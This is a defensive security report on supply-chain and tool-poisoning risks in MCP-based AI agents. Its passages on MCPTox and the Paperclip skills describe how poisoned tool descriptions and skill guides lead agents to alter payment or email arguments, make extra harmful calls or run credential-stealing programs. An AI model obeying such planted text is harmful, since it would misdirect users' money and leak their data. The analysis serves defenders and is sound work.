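A host can reasonably use hints to decide when to interrupt a person. If an agent clearing out old files selects a deletion tool, the host can list the files and ask before deleting them, while letting a trusted search tool run without a prompt. This sorting matters more as tools gain the power to act. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of about 177,000 tools in which the share that modify an outside environment rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

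The case is strongest when the deployer runs the server itself. If the invoice firm wrote a server to look up suppliers in its own database, its programmers would know whether the lookup tool changes anything, and could correct the annotation whenever they changed the code. The annotation would then be a convenient way to tell its host what the firm already knows. The evidence behind it would be the firm's code review and tests.

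A policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to tool calls, can also combine hints with other information. For example, it might block tools marked as open-world once the agent has read private data. No single annotation can describe this kind of risk, because it depends on which other tools are in the session. Hungerford and colleagues argue that the hints need not be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other signals. This seems right for rules that add caution, but if a false hint could switch a rule off, the engine would be no more reliable than the publisher.

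Annotations have seen modest use so far. When the post appeared, no MCP host let users filter tools by annotation, and none displayed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies wanted more annotations. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that must be guaranteed.

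### Descriptions and tool poisoning

A host can ignore a tool's annotations, but if it leaves out the description, the model has little information for choosing a tool. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification's warning about untrusted content covers "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". But that warning is addressed to host developers and does not stop the model from reading the description as trusted context.

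In tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a tool whose description contains instructions to the model, either alongside or in place of an account of what the tool does. The agent may follow these instructions while carrying out an ordinary user request, even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total, used language models to draft poisoned descriptions suited to each server, and checked the drafts by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, but their breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. In each test, they placed one poisoned description in the model's instructions beside the server's genuine tools, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tool call it proposed.

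They counted an attack as successful if the model proposed using a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. The attacks were of three types:

- The user asks for the poisoned tool's apparent function, and its description directs the agent to do something else with a genuine tool. This succeeded in 36.7% of cases on average.
- The description presents a rule for some other kind of task, and the agent makes an extra, harmful call when the user requests that task. The average was 26.7%.
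- The description causes the agent to change an argument in a call that the user did want. The average was 46.7%.

The last type is the most worrying for the invoice firm. The converter's description could, in principle, lead the agent to change the recipient of an email or the account number in a payment. The agent would still call the right tool at the expected moment, so a log that recorded only tool names would look normal.

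Wang and his co-authors tested 16 models in 20 settings, running some models both with and without a reasoning mode. The average attack success rate across the settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, which was below 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious text. This is weaker evidence of safety than a refusal, because different wording might have worked.

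The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence for this is mixed. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the other Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. But with reasoning on, the 235b model was less vulnerable than the 32b model, and the 14b model was less vulnerable than the 8b model.

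The wording of the attack mattered greatly. When the researchers took malicious texts that an older benchmark places in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead, almost none worked. Adding stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its other instructions raised the success rate only slightly, so a filter that searches for such phrases would miss many effective attacks. The test cases were not optimised against any defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

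In other respects the figures may overstate the danger to a deployed agent. The researchers judged success by the call the model proposed, before any approval dialog or gateway could have stopped it. They also excluded invalid outputs, which the host could not have used, from the rates.

These results are from 2025, and deployers have since moved to newer models. Later papers can make the figures look more recent than they are. Acharya and Gupta (2026) repeat the 72.8% figure for o1-mini as evidence that even highly capable models are vulnerable, but they did not measure it again, and they give the number of test cases as 1,312. A deployer cannot tell from the MCPTox figures whether its current model is more or less vulnerable than those in the study. The test cases are public, so it can run them on its own model and host, and should rerun them when either changes.

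A description can also mislead an agent without containing an instruction. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70% for an attack in which a tool's description claims that the tool is the best option, and similar rates for an attack in which a malicious description changes how the agent uses a harmless tool. A claim to be the best option is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, and an honest publisher might make one.

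### How often descriptions match the code

Tool descriptions can be wrong without any attack. Programmers change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they never finish. Two studies from 2026 measured how common this is by comparing publishers' descriptions with what their code does.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch formally. Let F be a tool's function and E the set of effects it has on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if

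F(claimed) ≠ F(actual) or E(actual) ⊈ E(claimed)

A tool does not match its description if it does a different job from the one described or has an effect that the description leaves out. A description can still match if it warns of effects that never occur.

The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, checks the tools without running them. It collects the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and records sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares the code with the description. Because the wording of the question affects the answer, the program prompts the model twice, once to ask whether the code and description are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the program uses a further prompt to decide between them.

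DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. They came from 775 servers, or 35% of the sample, and 183 of those servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's function. Most often, the code did not do everything in the description. The other quarter, around 470 tools or a little under 3% of those with descriptions, mainly had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. This share is closer to the risk that worries the invoice firm than the headline figure is.

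In two of the study's examples, a tool's description did not match its code. One tool was described as converting a *local* PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an external service. Another tool, for placing orders on an exchange, was described as showing a confirmation prompt that required the user's explicit approval, but its code submitted the order directly. Anyone who relied on these descriptions to write "the converter works locally" or "a person approves each order" in an assurance argument would have been wrong.

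To check DCIChecker's accuracy, the researchers examined 400 results by hand, half of them flagged and half passed. Of the 200 flagged tools, 8 were false alarms, and 5 of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch that the program had missed. They report that the program finds 97% of mismatches, but that figure applies only to an evenly split sample. In the full set, passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of them have a mismatch, as in the sample, the program missed roughly 380. The true total would then be about 2,200 tools, or 13% of those with descriptions, and the program would have found about 83% of them. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five missed cases.

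*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger sample of 10,240 servers in several programming languages. Its program, MCPDiFF, uses a language model to summarise the features in each server's code and documentation, then measures what share of the features in the code also appear in the documentation. The match was complete in 5,303 servers and at least 80% in another 3,544. It was below 80% in the remaining 1,393 servers (13.6%), including 314 where it was below 40%.

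One server for a brokerage had functions for submitting and cancelling orders that its documentation did not mention. Severe mismatches were rare among the most popular servers, though some widely used ones departed from their documentation. Only 17 of the 41 servers in the "official" category matched their documentation completely, so an official label is poor evidence of an accurate description, although the category is small.

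The two studies measure different things, so the similarity between 11.2% and 13.6% is a coincidence. One is a percentage of tools and the other a percentage of servers. Li and colleagues compared the code with README and manifest files, which may not be the text that the model reads, and they ignored documented behaviour that the code did not implement. Their program also starts from any function that no other function calls, so some of the undocumented functions it found may not be available to an agent.

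Shi and colleagues report that their own version of MCPDiFF caught 90 of 197 confirmed mismatches, while DCIChecker caught 192. The comparison is heavily biased towards DCIChecker, because all but five of the 197 came from tools it had already flagged.

Neither study can establish why a mismatch exists, so the rates do not measure malice. Both also rely on a language model to read text that the publisher controls, and a hostile publisher could write a description to influence the checker as well as the agent. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, presents an auditing tool that is designed to treat everything it examines as untrusted for this reason. A study of source code also cannot cover a remote server unless the publisher makes the code available and runs that same code.

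These rates give the invoice firm reason to doubt any particular description, but they do not show whether the converter's description is true. The firm could get evidence about the installed version by having a programmer compare its files with the description, but it cannot do this for the accounting service.

### What the firm can claim from a description

A tool's description is good evidence for one narrow claim, that the host gave the model this exact text on this date. To make that claim, the firm needs its host to save each tool's name, description, schema and annotations as they enter the model's context, along with the time and the server they came from.

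Asking the server for its tool list afterwards is an unreliable way to find out what the model saw, since the list can change over time and vary with credentials. According to Model Context Protocol, every tool list since the July 2026 revision has also carried a suggested lifetime, during which a host can reuse its stored copy. The model may therefore have worked from an older version than the one the server now supplies.

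The record is useful even if the description is false. If the agent pays the wrong account, an investigator can check whether any tool's description contained an instruction about account numbers. The firm can compare the records from two dates to see whether the text has changed. If the converter's publisher promised that it works locally, the firm has proof of the promise, though not proof that the converter does work locally.

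## Postmark-mcp and a pinned server that kept changing

What a deployer learns about a tool server applies only to the version it examined. In September 2025, the developer of an email tool server released several harmless versions and then one that stole users' mail.

Postmark sends email for other companies' software and keeps the code of its official MCP server on GitHub. A developer with the account name phanpak copied this code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident, so npm had no genuine package for users to compare it with.

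The early versions sent email as their users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message, so the developer received a hidden copy. The agent still called the right tool with the right arguments, and the message still arrived. Because the package added the extra recipient after the call, the host's log would list only the recipients the agent had chosen. The invoice firm's email package could send every supplier's bank details to its developer in the same way.

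### What Koi observed and what it estimated

Researchers at Koi, a company that sells software for vetting packages, found the added line after the company's monitoring system flagged a change in the package's behaviour in version 1.0.16. This part of Koi's report is reliable because anyone with a copy of the package could check it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

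The scale of the theft is much less certain, and Koi describes its own figures as guesswork. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and counted each of those as one organisation, for a total of 300. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, they would have sent the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and one organisation can download a package many times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the estimate of 300 organisations but derives it from 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

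The Hacker News (2025) reports that phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before turning malicious, but on these dates this package was clean for only about two days. The 1,500 downloads would then be nearly all of the package's total, and some would have been of clean versions. Koi names no affected organisations, and the true number could be far below 300.

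The developer deleted the package from npm and gave Koi no explanation. The deletion left installed copies in place, and they would keep sending emails to the developer until someone noticed. Postmark could only tell users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

### What the invoice firm could have learned the day before

If the invoice firm had considered the package on 16 September, a programmer who reviewed the code and compared it with the tool's description would have found a working email tool with no hidden recipient and no mismatch. Those findings would have been correct, but they would not have applied to the next day's release.

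A check on the publisher would have been more useful. Postmark tells customers to avoid any package that claims to come from it but isn't listed in its official documentation, and this one wasn't. The check would have shown that phanpak was not Postmark, but not that phanpak planned to steal anything. Many honest volunteers publish unofficial connectors, and a firm that rejected them all would have few servers to choose from. Island, a security company that scanned 33,563 published MCP packages, found that 92% of those with an identifiable owner did not match an organisation that GitHub had verified. Even a match confirms only that the owner controls a particular web domain.

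The firm would have learned very little from the download count, which only measures how often people and machines fetched the package. People who fetch a package rarely read its code.

The developer's track record would have misled a reviewer. Koi describes a software engineer with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News counts 31 other npm packages under the same account. The clean versions also made the package look more mature than it was. They all came out within about two days, so the package's age would have been a better warning than its version number. Even a long history would have been weak evidence about a new release, because past use is evidence about the old code, as with the reliability bound after an upgrade.

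Two simple precautions would have worked after the bad release. The firm could have sent a test message from each new version and checked the recipients in Postmark's delivery log, which the package does not write. That test could have missed a more careful thief who copied only some messages. The firm could also have waited two weeks before adopting new releases, since Koi published its report on 25 September, eight days after version 1.0.16 appeared. A delay works only if somebody else is examining new releases in the meantime.

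Containment is harder when a package sends its messages directly to an outside delivery service, because those messages bypass the firm's mail gateway. The firm would have to apply its rule about approved recipients to requests sent to that service as well.

### Skills that turned malicious after people installed them

An attacker used a similar method in July 2026 on skills.sh, a skill marketplace run by the web hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records. Zenity sells security products for agents, but the report gives dates and technical details that others can check.

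- **2 July:** The attacker copied the complete source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name, and registered a web domain that contained a misspelling of the tool's name.
- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone.
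- **11 July:** The attacker added a setup guide to the skills. It instructed agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. That day the skills reached number eight on the marketplace's trending list.
- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

On 10 July, the malicious code was in the repository but not in the skill files, so a reviewer could have found it only by reading the rest of the repository. After 11 July, the skill files contained the harmful command, but it was easy to miss because the main files described legitimate tasks. The command was in a secondary document that an agent would open only when Paperclip needed installing. Several skills led to that document through references to other skills, so a reviewer has to follow every reference.

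By 2 August, the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs for the malicious skills. Zenity warns that this is not a count of users and says it doesn't know how many victims there were. The total may be so high because people installed all six skills as a set and the site counted each one separately. On 11 July, the six skills had 46,600 installs between them and the leading one had 7,800, so all six had almost the same number. Individual skills later showed close to 300,000 installs, which may be nearer to the number of times someone installed the set.

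The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days, so a two-week delay would not have protected anyone from them. Yet *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) records that skills.sh had already added scanners from three security companies. One reason the skills lasted longer may be that the PyPI packages contained the password-stealing program itself, while the skills contained a guide in ordinary English and a short command to fetch that program.

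Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an argument by Noma Security, another vendor, that skills resist this kind of switch because they are usually static files that users have to update by hand. The argument holds for someone who installed the Paperclip skills before 11 July and never updated them. Anyone who installed them later got the malicious text under the same name. Because that text told the agent to fetch a program from the attacker's server, the attacker could change the program at any time without changing the skill.

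### How pinning works

The usual defence against unwanted changes is pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a component. Many local servers start through a launcher, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python, which downloads and runs the package named in one line of the host's settings. If that line specifies the latest version, the launcher can fetch new code the next time the agent starts. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends adding an exact number, such as 1.2.3, so that the agent does not get 1.2.4 until someone edits the line.

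A firm that had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. A firm that first installed the package on 18 September and then pinned it would have locked in the version that stole copies of its emails. Pinning preserves the version the deployer reviewed, so the protection it gives depends on the quality of that review.

A version pin also covers just one package. Most packages need others, called dependencies, which usually have their own dependencies. Publishers often declare these as a range, such as "1.12.3 or later", and the launcher picks a recent release within that range each time it builds the server's environment. Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) discussed an MCP server for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which broke because the launcher had automatically updated the server's dependencies. Dressler fixed the problem by requiring exactly version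 1.12.3 of the MCP software kit instead of "1.12.3 or later", though the kit's own dependencies could still change.

A lock file solves this more completely. It lists every package the server needs, directly or indirectly, with an exact version. A hash-pinned lock file also records a hash of each package, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. The installer recomputes the hash after downloading and rejects any package that doesn't match, even if the name and version are correct.

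### The pinned server in Corelight's lab

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a case that James Lagermann discovered on an administrator's workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. The settings named one exact release of an MCP server, and nobody edited them. Over five weeks, the server's version number stayed the same, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP software kit and the libraries for cryptography and login tokens.

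One of the community-made servers in the lab had a hash-pinned lock file, but the launcher, uvx, didn't use it. Developers' tools use the lock file in a project's source folder to recreate the project's environment. The launcher instead installed the server as an ordinary package and chose dependency versions from the ranges the package declared, so the publisher's pinning had no effect on the user's machine.

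Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and the launcher mostly reused a stored copy of the environment. The store still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. Each rebuild could pick up a dependency that an attacker has taken over. Suppose a compromised version stays on the registry for six hours before someone removes it. A launcher that rebuilds every 48 hours and accepts the newest version has a one in eight chance (6/48) of rebuilding during those six hours.

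Lagermann did not find that any of the 23 changes was malicious, and one workstation can't show how common the problem is. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them (coincidentally the same as the number of packages), the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, or at each installation or image build. Servers that fetch at each launch are more exposed than the others, but the article does not count the two groups separately. Lagermann adds that every administrator he has spoken to had at least one server with the problem, but this is anecdotal, and his company sells network monitoring.

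Corelight then tried freezing five servers. It pinned each to a specific commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a hash-pinned lock file, turned off update checks, and started the installed program directly instead of through the launcher. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the first day's list every time. This is good evidence that freezing works, at least for keeping the packages the same.

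| Arrangement | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Local server set to "latest" | The package's name | The server and its dependencies |
| Local server pinned to a version | The server's own package | Any dependency declared as a range |
| Local server frozen from a hash-pinned lock file | The server and all listed packages | Anything the server downloads while it runs |
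| Remote server | The address | Everything behind the address |

Frozen code gets old. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these mattered for security. Freezing a server keeps out later malicious releases, but it also keeps out later fixes, so someone has to watch for known flaws, update the lock file and test the result. Lagermann's own servers are checked for vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning if one is found. Abandoned servers will get no fixes, and coding agents still install them, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026).

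A firm without Lagermann's time could update less often. With a refresh every 30 days, the chance of installing the six-hour malicious release falls to 6/720, or less than 1%, but the firm might go a month without an important fix. A sensible compromise is to refresh on a schedule and update sooner when a serious flaw needs fixing.

A deployer can delegate some of the work of reviewing server updates. Docker pins the servers in its MCP catalogue to specific commits, and AI agents review changes before a person decides whether to update the pin. Docker acknowledges that hostile text in the code could mislead the reviewing agents too. A deployer who uses the catalogue still has to trust Docker's judgement, but that may be easier to justify than trusting hundreds of separate publishers.

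Pinning also depends on the software that enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that a flaw in four widely used coding agents let an attacker replace a plugin that the user had pinned by hash. AIR is a security vendor announcing its own discovery, but the claim is a good reason to compare the installed files with the recorded list, as Corelight did.

### Remote servers and OX Security's percentages

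The invoice firm can pin its email package and file converter to fixed versions, but not its accounting service, because its settings contain only an address for that service.

A server's address may also change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that OX Security, a software supply-chain security vendor, examined 5,095 server hostnames from three public registries. More than 2% no longer led to a server, and some of the domain names were for sale. A buyer could put a new server at the old address, and any host that still had the address in its settings would connect to the new server.

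In autumn 2026, OX published a separate report, *Plug and Pray*, based on its analysis between July and October of 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives two easily misread figures for MCP servers: 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, and 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed.

The article does not state whether the 67% describes all the MCP servers in the study or only the suspicious ones. If it describes all of them, deployers cannot verify the running code of two-thirds of the available servers. If it describes only the suspicious ones, it shows where malicious publishers tend to operate but does not describe ordinary servers. Either way, the figure is not a share of the servers that companies actually use, because a server with a million users counts the same as one with none.

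The 82% must be a share of the malicious servers, because otherwise more than four in five of all MCP servers would be malicious and OX would have had little reason to report separately on the ones it flagged. About 18% of the malicious servers therefore had at least one clean version first, as `postmark-mcp` did. The true share may be higher, because OX recorded the first version it observed, and a server that turned malicious before the study began would look as if it had always been malicious.

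The 82% figure gives deployers a reason to review a server carefully before first installing it. Pinning doesn't help if the server was malicious from the start, and a monitor that looks for changes between versions has no clean version to compare against, so these methods apply only to the other 18%.

With a remote server, the firm can at least compare saved copies of the tool descriptions over time. mcpseal automates this by recording a hash of every tool definition and reporting any that change. The firm could then stop the agent until someone has read the new text. But a remote email service could start copying messages without changing its descriptions, so an unchanged hash doesn't show whether the code has changed.

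### What signed provenance proves

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not where it came from. Software registries use signed provenance to show origin, through an attestation that links a package to its source code. npm has offered it since October 2023, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*.

1. The publisher keeps the source code in a repository and has an outside build service turn a particular commit into a package.
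2. The build service proves its identity to a signing authority, which issues a certificate that lasts only a few minutes.
3. The build service signs a statement containing the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions it followed.
4. The registry publishes the statement next to the package, and a public log keeps a record of the signature.
5. The deployer's software computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the statement and the signature.

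If the check succeeds, the deployer knows that the build service produced the file, and which repository and build instructions the service used. This makes reviewing the source code much more useful, because the deployer can connect the code it reviewed to the package it installed. The check also prevents an attacker who has stolen only the publisher's npm password from passing off a package as the product of the usual build.

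A build service's signed statement does not show that the code is harmless. Phanpak could have put the code, including the line that copied every email, in a public repository and had a build service sign the result, and the signed statement would still have been entirely true. But it would have named a repository outside Postmark's organisation, which would have alerted a deployer who knew where Postmark keeps its code.

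A signed statement naming a package's repository and build workflow does not show that the package matches the readable source. The second PyPI package in the Paperclip campaign had a harmless-looking public repository, but its build instructions downloaded a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published that instead. The package reached PyPI through trusted publishing, which lets PyPI accept packages from a named build workflow without a password. A signed statement could therefore have been accurate, and a deployer would have had to read the build instructions to discover that the code came from elsewhere.

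OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes the reverse arrangement, in which an entry in the official MCP Registry linked to a clean PyPI package and a malicious GitHub repository. A scan of the package would have found nothing, but anyone who installed from the repository would have got the malicious code, so the deployer has to check the copy it will run.

Developers who publish MCP servers on npm can use its signing as they would for any other package, so SecureWorld goes too far in arguing that the agent ecosystem has none of these controls. Some publishers sign in other ways. In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Lawrence (2026) explains that Apollo, a software company, attests its server's container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program and its dependencies. For Linux and Windows programs, she advises deployers to build from a pinned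 commit themselves. Apollo is auditing its own product here, but the audit is unusually clear about what is left to the deployer.

Build provenance cannot prove what a remote server is running. The accounting publisher could sign a good package and run something else. To prove that it runs the signed package, the publisher would need something like hardware that measures the running program and signs the measurement.

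### Attested Tool-Server Admission

In June 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposed adding signed statements to MCP connections. The paper describes a system already in use at Metere's company, Enclawed, and presents it as a possible extension to the protocol. The host would admit a server as follows.

1. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed location on its own website. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and a clearance level, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. It can also list the web addresses where the document is valid.
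2. The host fetches the document and looks up the signer's key in a list of keys that the deployer trusts. It checks that the key has not expired and that its owner has authority to approve this clearance level.
3. The host verifies the signature, confirms that the clearance is high enough for the data involved, and checks the server's address against any list in the document.
4. When the agent requests a tool, the host looks for its name on a list that the deployer has approved for that server. If the name is missing, the host refuses the call before anything reaches the network.
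5. The host records each decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

In strict mode, a failure at any step blocks the connection or the call. A more permissive mode only warns when a server fails the clearance checks.

If the checks pass, the deployer knows that someone it trusts has approved a server with this identity for this class of data. The list of approved tools is useful even without the signatures. If the invoice firm approved only the accounting service's tools for looking up records and preparing payments, a misled agent could not call a tool that deletes the ledger.

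But the signed document contains no hash of the server's code. The version is a label the publisher writes, so the document would stay valid if the publisher changed the code and kept the label. Metere also lists withdrawing individual documents as future work. Until then, a deployer who learned that an approved server had turned malicious would have to block the server or stop trusting the signer's key.

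Metere says that the proposal does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its approved tools. `postmark-mcp` misbehaved in this way. A host that trusted only Postmark's key would have refused the package, but one that trusted phanpak's key would have admitted version 1.0.16, because sending email was an approved tool.

The paper tests whether attacks can get past the checks. A language model generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all. The large numbers add less than they seem to, because an exact comparison rejects every name that is not on the list, and a model without the signing key can't produce a valid signature. A smaller set of hand-checked attacks was more informative and exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to a web address, which Metere then fixed.

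Even in the example that inspired the project, there was no document from the server's operator. Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server, but Google doesn't publish one, so Enclawed signed its own connector for Gmail and treated the signature as the approval. That signature records Enclawed's decision to use the server, but it provides no evidence from Google about the server itself.

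MCP does not appear to have adopted any of this. As of June, Metere had not yet submitted the proposal. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* explains that the protocol's July release clarified the rules for authorization, but that change does not require a server to prove what code it runs. The release also removed the opening handshake, which the proposal had offered as a second way to deliver the signed document. A local server has no website where it can publish the document, so the proposal would now need another way to deliver it for servers like the invoice firm's email package.

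## A scan of 19,000 servers and a test of 11 marketplaces

Few deployers can pay a programmer to read every server they install. Many instead run a scanner, a program that searches code or descriptions for signs of danger, or pick a server from a marketplace and assume somebody there has checked it. The invoice firm might do both for its file converter. How much a clean scan adds to the firm's assurance argument depends on how often the scanner misses a dangerous server, and that figure is hard to get.

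### Trend Micro's scan, stage by stage

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security software company Trend Micro describe a scan of the source code of about 19,000 open-source MCP servers. They were looking for vulnerabilities (mistakes that an attacker could exploit), not malicious publishers.

1. An agent built on Google's Gemini model read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers looked at several reports and found that the agent was flagging every potential issue, although its prompt told it not to.
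2. The same model, with a new prompt that asked for a critical assessment, cut the list to just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 from that list.
4. An agent built on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the sample against the source code and kept 438.
5. The researchers reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

The 93 flaws were in 68 repositories. The most common type was SQL injection (26%), in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Another 22.5% were remote code execution, and 19% were path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

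The researchers rejected more than half of the 438 findings (56.4%) because the agent had ignored the surrounding code. In some cases it warned that an attacker could write to a database when the server already let its users do that. In 17% of instances it reported missing authentication, which the researchers had told it to exclude. They concede that some of the findings they rejected for lack of context might still be exploitable, so another reviewer might have reached a number other than 93.

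The article also links the flaws to AI-written code. About 29 of the 68 repositories (42.6%) showed signs of it, compared with an estimate of at least 20% for all repositories. But these signs include emoji in source files and heavy error handling, and each appears in anywhere from 8.3% to 50.3% of all repositories. The comparison between 42.6% and 20% is weak unless both figures come from the same test.

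### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are correct. For the Claude agent it was 93/438, or 21.2%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the scanner reports:

recall = flaws reported / (flaws reported + flaws missed)

Poor precision mainly wastes time, because someone has to look at each false alarm. Poor recall does more damage to an assurance argument. The invoice firm will reject or repair any server that fails the scan, so its argument will include only servers that passed, and the only scanning errors left among those are missed flaws.

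Trend Micro did not measure recall. Nobody read the 1,849 sampled findings that the Claude agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser assume that the agent kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. At 60%, the sample would have contained 155 real flaws, and 62 of them would have been among the discards, or about one in every 30 discards. The researchers could have tested the assumption by reading 300 discards, which at that rate should have contained about ten real flaws. This would have measured only the last filter, because the first agent may have missed some flaws and the second pass may have discarded others.

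Measuring a scanner's recall is difficult because someone has to find the flaws it missed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked an MCP scanner against 414 manual labels, including labels for 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Precision was 56% overall. It was 79% to 93% for problems with a fixed textual pattern, such as a dependency with no version limit, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value. Recall was high within the labelled sample, but the study states that nobody can identify recall for the whole population because the true number of problems in unscanned code is unknown. Even if a reviewer found no flaws in the 120 files where the scanner had found nothing, up to about 2.5% of such files could still be flawed, at 95% confidence.

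### Checking the extrapolation

Trend Micro's headline estimate is that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable, or 4%, with a range from 600 to 1,650. The article describes this figure in one place as a number of vulnerabilities and in another as a number of repositories. It comes from this calculation:

93 / 2,287 × 19,000 ≈ 770

The fraction is a rate per finding, because the researchers sampled findings. Multiplying it by the number of repositories would make sense only if each repository had exactly one finding. Applied to the list that the sample came from, the same rate gives

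93 / 2,287 × 15,000 ≈ 610

That is an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities, with a sampling range of roughly 500 to 740. The number of vulnerable servers may be lower, since one server can have several flaws.

The published numbers are enough to estimate an upper limit on how many vulnerable repositories the full list would lead to. The sample contained about 15% of the findings on the list and led to 68 vulnerable repositories. If every vulnerable repository had one real flaw, the full list would lead to about 68/0.15, or 450 repositories, which is a little over 2% of the total. Repositories with several flaws had more chances to enter the sample, so the true number would be lower. This limit covers only flaws that would have passed every stage of the process. The real share of exploitable servers could be higher than 4% if the agents missed enough flaws.

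### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of servers are exploitable, and that a scanner catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 servers, 40 are exploitable. The scanner flags 24 of them and passes 16. It also flags 96 of the other 960 and passes 864. Of the 880 servers that pass, 16 are exploitable, or about 1.8%.

In general, if p is the share of exploitable servers, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms, then

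P(exploitable, given a pass) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A deployer with ten servers that passed has about a 17% chance that at least one is exploitable, since 1 − 0.982¹⁰ ≈ 0.17. The result depends heavily on recall:

| Recall | Chance that one passing server is exploitable | Chance that at least one of ten is |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 4.0% | 34% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 30% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 17% |
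| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

The false-alarm rate has little effect here. With recall at 60%, raising it from 10% to 30% increases the chance that a passing server has a problem the scan missed only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

The last column assumes that the servers are independent, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in another more likely. In practice, servers often share libraries, and a firm may install several from one publisher, so a single bad library could make four or five exploitable at once. This dependence would usually lower the chance of at least one exploitable server below 17%, but several servers would more often be compromised together.

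The formula also treats recall as fixed. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a malicious publisher can run a freely available scanner before release and revise the code until the code passes. The scanner's recall on that publisher's code could then be close to zero, regardless of its recall on older samples.

### Tests on known samples

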